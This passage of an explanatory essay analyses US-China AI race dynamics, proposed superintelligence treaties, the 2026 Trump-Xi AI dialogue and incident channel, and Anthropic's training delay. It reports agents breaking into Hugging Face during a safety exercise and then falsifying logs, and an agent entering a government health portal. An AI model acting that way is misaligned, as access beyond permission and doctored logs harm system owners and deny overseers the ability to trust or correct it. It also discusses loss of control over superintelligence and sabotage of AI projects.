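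A wide gap gives Gan's leader more time, but it is not always safer either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing that work, note that a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies.

### Making a breakout less tempting

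Tan thinks verification would slow a race during development but leave it unstable at the end, when one last secret step might win everything. Tan's remedy for that stage is to make the winner share the prize.

Under Gan's payoffs, requiring the winner to share control could help or backfire. Giving up a sixteenth of its control would lower T from 3.2 to 3.0 and shrink the window needed from 6.9 months to 5.2, but it would also raise the loser's payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, making the loser less eager to restart. If the winner had to give up more than an eighth, the loser would rather take its share than race, and the threat that deters cheating would disappear. The winner could also break its promise to share.

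Fear of the technology could remove the temptation by turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a treaty in a trust dilemma would not strictly need enforcement if each side was sure that the other would comply. Gan's example assumes a 20% risk from one country advancing alone. If that risk were above 34%, T would fall below C and the game would become a trust dilemma. Each government would still want inspectors, since it could not be sure that the other saw the risk the same way.

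## What agreements on superintelligence have been proposed, and what has been agreed?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, their leaders had also reached an unwritten understanding that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. They had not agreed on any limits to AI development.

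Researchers have proposed much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The treaty would stop nearly all work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no treaty.

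| Proposal | What stops | Who has to agree | What happens to a violator | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Nuclear treaties and inspections |
| Technology for restraint | The follower's most dangerous research | The leader and the follower | The bargain ends and the race resumes | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
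| Threat of sabotage | Any country's attempt to dominate the others | Nobody | Rivals disable its project | Nuclear deterrence |

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers think that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. Their draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* adds that further training of a finished model would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

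These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would need. Training methods also improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models, and a technical body would be able to change the limits in response.

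Countries would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to a monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its peak speed, it would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore run small experiments, but it could hardly train a banned model before its chips were out of date.

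Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers found ways to train AI with much less computing power. The draft therefore restricts research on such methods, on more efficient chips, and on ways of spreading a training run over many sites. One precedent it cites is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information "born secret", or classified as soon as anyone thought of it. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people can develop a new training method with little equipment, and the same method might also reduce the computing power needed for an ordinary medical model.

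Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide everything by consensus. A training run between the two thresholds would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. This gives a veto to each of the two countries whose consent matters most, unlike Baruch's plan of 1946, which tried to take away the great powers' veto. Either country could presumably block a finding that it had cheated. But the other could respond without the council's permission, because the draft lets any party act on credible evidence and has the council review the use of force.

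Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating would have five days to answer an inquiry. Penalties would begin with trade restrictions and visa bans. If nothing else worked, or in an emergency, a party could carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on the project. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped. These terms settle many of the questions that Iklé accused negotiators of neglecting. But a government may still be afraid to impose an agreed penalty on a nuclear power.

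Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from it in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. MIRI's rule would prevent a country from leaving and then building what the treaty bans, but it comes close to forbidding withdrawal. Laird and Packard accepted the 1972 missile defence treaty partly because the United States could leave it and build defences.

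### What the United States would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal everyone would lose the benefits of better AI, AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could reveal secrets. The United States would also give up its lead. None of the successful treaties in the earlier cases required a leading power to give up that much. Even in 1922, when the United States scrapped unfinished battleships, it kept its navy level with Britain's and ahead of Japan's.

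MIRI replies that the lead isn't worth the danger. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments spend heavily to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts that estimate, but a government that puts the risk at 1% and expects to win the race would see the treaty as a very large concession.

The draft treaty would also have to cover the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country with security promises, access to AI for permitted uses and, where necessary, sanctions. This seems plausible for countries that buy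 chips from American or Chinese companies, at least while both powers want the treaty to work.

MIRI also admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. It answers that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible, and that the text should be ready by then. The Cuban missile crisis came before two agreements that had been stuck for years. A crisis is a bad time to write a 15-article treaty from scratch, so a draft is worth having even if one doubts that governments will ever use it.

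MIRI expects governments to approach the treaty in stages. First, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for acts like attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits while testing the verification methods together, and other countries would join at the end. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage.

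### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from nuclear-armed countries to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might soon be many more nuclear states. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. They attribute this in part to the civilian help and to American and Soviet promises to defend allies.

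Their model applies the trade to a race between a leader and a follower to build "transformative" AI, which would give a large advantage to the first country to build it. Along the way, both make smaller discoveries that are useful but sometimes harm everyone. The leader can offer to share some of these discoveries if the follower stays out of the race.

Paying the follower to stop would not work. If the leader made regular payments, the follower would fall further behind each year until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries avoids both problems because it keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

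When the prize for winning is large and the smaller discoveries are also valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close presumably thinks it has a good chance of winning, and a leader that is far ahead has no need to give anything away. China's lag of three to nine months might be in the right range, but the model's units can't be converted into months.

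The bargain does not depend on perfect monitoring either. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader can hide a discovery only if it sells no products based on it. They suggest a simple rule: the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

The shared technology could help the follower build what it has promised not to build. In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The danger seems worse with AI, because the methods that improve a medical assistant may also improve a system that does AI research. The leader could reduce the danger by sharing finished applications instead of methods, but then the follower would not learn enough to maintain its threat to race, and the bargain depends on that threat.

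This arrangement would not prevent superintelligence. The leader would keep developing it, but with less pressure to cut corners because no rival would be close behind. That would help if the main danger is haste, but not if nobody can work out how to control such a system even with plenty of time.

American policy has also been moving away from cooperation with China. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips that they rent in other countries. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

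### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy. Under their idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, if one country seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might hack the training run, recruit an insider to sabotage it or, if nothing else worked, bomb the building. A government that expected this response would not try to dominate the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that something like this deterrence already exists, just as nuclear deterrence existed before anyone signed a treaty about it.

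This approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to trust a promise or admit an inspector. But the threat has to be believable, and according to the RAND essay on stability, it is doubtful that either country could stop the other's AI programme without using nuclear weapons. History gives this doubt some support. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

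Supporters can reply that sabotage can be covert and need not be so dramatic. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines, and its nuclear programme kept growing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. A country whose rival would otherwise win permanently within a year would need sabotage to work better than that, and more than once.

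A saboteur also has to find the project in time, so each country still needs verification and has to rely on its own spies for it. MIRI's draft also allows force, but it adds inspectors, a procedure for answering accusations and rules about when to stop. These should at least reduce the chance of an attack on a country that has done nothing wrong.

Wang now puts more stress on the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, which sabotage does not address. As Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of one a thousand times more capable than they are, VOA reported. Deterrence might keep either rival from winning while both slowly lost control of what they were building.

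### A pause with an end date, or a convention later

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) includes a five-year pause, which is easier to accept than an indefinite halt. But five years may still be too long, since cooperation lasts only about 19 months in Gan's main example. A supporter of Plan A could reply that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) has proposed that governments hold a global convention to settle the rules once AI begins to speed up its own development. Governments would not have to define superintelligence years in advance, and they would give up almost nothing by promising to attend.

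The meeting would be difficult because it would begin when the leader had the most reason to think it was winning, and it would have to be quick. The Washington conference of 1921 produced a treaty in 12 weeks, but Hughes arrived with a list of ships to scrap and each navy already knew what the others had. The missile talks that began in 1969 took two and a half years. An AI convention would probably need much of its text drafted, and some inspections working, before anyone called the meeting.

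### The dialogue and the incident channel

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation followed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi would start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said much the same, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement after the summit and noted that the Chinese statement gave no date.

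The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. The talks are therefore run by officials who handle tariffs, not by arms control specialists. This gives the talks a regular place in the calendar but could also expose them to the next trade dispute. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

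Xi then came to Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). He added that the guardrail was the Department of Justice.

The written results were modest. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence and a communication channel for incidents, in a passage also quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same two steps in nearly the same words. The White House also said that the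 leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Xinhua's list still calls it AI. Both texts refer to AI in general, so neither government promised anything about superintelligence in the narrower sense.

Xinhua added that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may be as useful as the AI channel, since the armed forces would quickly become involved in any AI incident that looked like an attack.

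### What counts as an incident?

Neither text explains what the channel is for, who would use it or what one side would have to tell the other. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out this gap at once. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash would count as an incident.

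Officials may have had in mind incidents like two recent ones described by VOA. Nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would want a fast way to tell China that it had not ordered an attack, and China would want some reason to believe it.

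Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and employ technical staff to run the channel. Domestic reporting would be useful in itself, because a government that knows about accidents in its own laboratories is better able to make promises about them to a rival. Companies might resist, though, because information they report to Washington could reach Beijing.

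China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to use the dialogue with the United States (Wu and Feng 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, Xinhua). Trump strongly prefers to negotiate outside the UN. This disagreement about where to negotiate may matter later, because MIRI's plan puts two countries in charge, while Beijing has told other countries that everyone should have a say.

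### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would be a practical start, because two countries cannot limit dangerous abilities unless they measure them in similar ways.

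Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

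No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that a week later neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither has said which operations are "major" or what the human has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The understanding goes further than the one of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented.

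Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The plan was a change from his position in September.

| Step | American account | Chinese account | Published details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | White House fact sheet | Official list of results | Topic and month of next meeting |
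| Incident channel | White House fact sheet | Official list of results | None |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Xi's general call for human control | None |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, to reporters | Xi's general call for coordination | None |

Trump's other remarks that week make the guardrails hard to interpret. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, VOA reported. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the day of the summit in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he promised guardrails, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

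These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. He may also not have decided. Either way, someone who believes the race is winner-take-all will want guardrails that don't restrict it.

Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. His reason was to keep the investment at home, but the ban would also leave more of the world's chips where Washington could inspect them or switch them off, which might help a future agreement.

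It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed a round for the 27th, but neither government seems to have published a result by early December. The talks in Shenzhen may have served as the November exchange, or the officials may have met quietly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

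Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks China's aim in the talks was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

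### Did the 1963 hotline lead to treaties?

The more hopeful view is that small steps lead to larger ones. Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", and that precedent looks encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that direct line on 20 June 1963, signed the test ban on 5 August and endorsed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in October. They later agreed to the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile agreements of 1972.

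The dates do not suggest that the hotline led to the test ban treaty. Kennedy announced the test ban talks on 10 June, ten days before the hotline agreement, and American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958. The hotline began working on 30 August, after both sides had signed the treaty.

A better explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis led to both the hotline and the treaties. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast its final acceptance on the radio to save time. The crisis made a faster link look necessary and gave both leaders a reason to want limits on weapons. If so, a hotline set up without a shared fright might not be followed by further agreements.

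The record of other hotlines supports this. India and Pakistan connected their army operations chiefs by telephone after their 1971 war. The line has helped them manage border clashes, but both countries went on to build nuclear weapons and tested them in 1998. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call and China refused.

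A channel can be valuable even if it doesn't lead to a treaty. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft from its carriers to help, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. An AI channel would have to do much the same thing, explaining a frightening event before the other side draws its own conclusion. The hotline worked partly because Moscow had some reason to believe the message. In an incident involving AI agents, the government sending the message might not yet know what had happened.

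The hotline was also easy to agree on because it took nothing away from either side. Limits on AI development would be much harder to agree on. The best sign that the dialogue was moving towards them would be a step in which each side gave something up, such as telling the other about a large training run before it starts. That would reveal a little about each country's progress and give intelligence agencies a statement to check.

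### When a company slows down by itself

Some of the pressure for restraint has come from the companies. In the weeks before the September summit, American AI executives were warning one another to slow down for the sake of public safety, KIOS reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed his proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Beijing would probably react the same way to any pause proposed by the side that is ahead.

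Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC after the Hugging Face break-in that the laboratories were responsible for what they built and could slow down whenever they liked, according to Now Finance. Earlier that month he had said that the United States could not pause because China would not. The two views are compatible, but together they leave competing companies to decide whether to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using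 each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is likely to have very little effect on the race. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's competitors would keep going and its own researchers could still make progress on smaller experiments. The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic might gain by using the six weeks to make its systems safer.

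A small delay could matter more if others copied it. Other American laboratories could do so without a treaty, and their government could check on them far more easily than on China. But a laboratory that waits while its rivals continue loses customers and influence, so Anthropic is unlikely to repeat the delay many times on its own.

It is less clear that a rival country would respond, and the Cold War has examples both ways. After the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear tests in 1958, the United States and Britain stopped too, but when Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. An important difference was that each side could detect most of the other's nuclear tests from a distance, but not its work on biological weapons. Anthropic's delay is more like the second case. China can see the company's data centres by satellite, but not whether the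 chips inside are training the next model or answering customers' questions.
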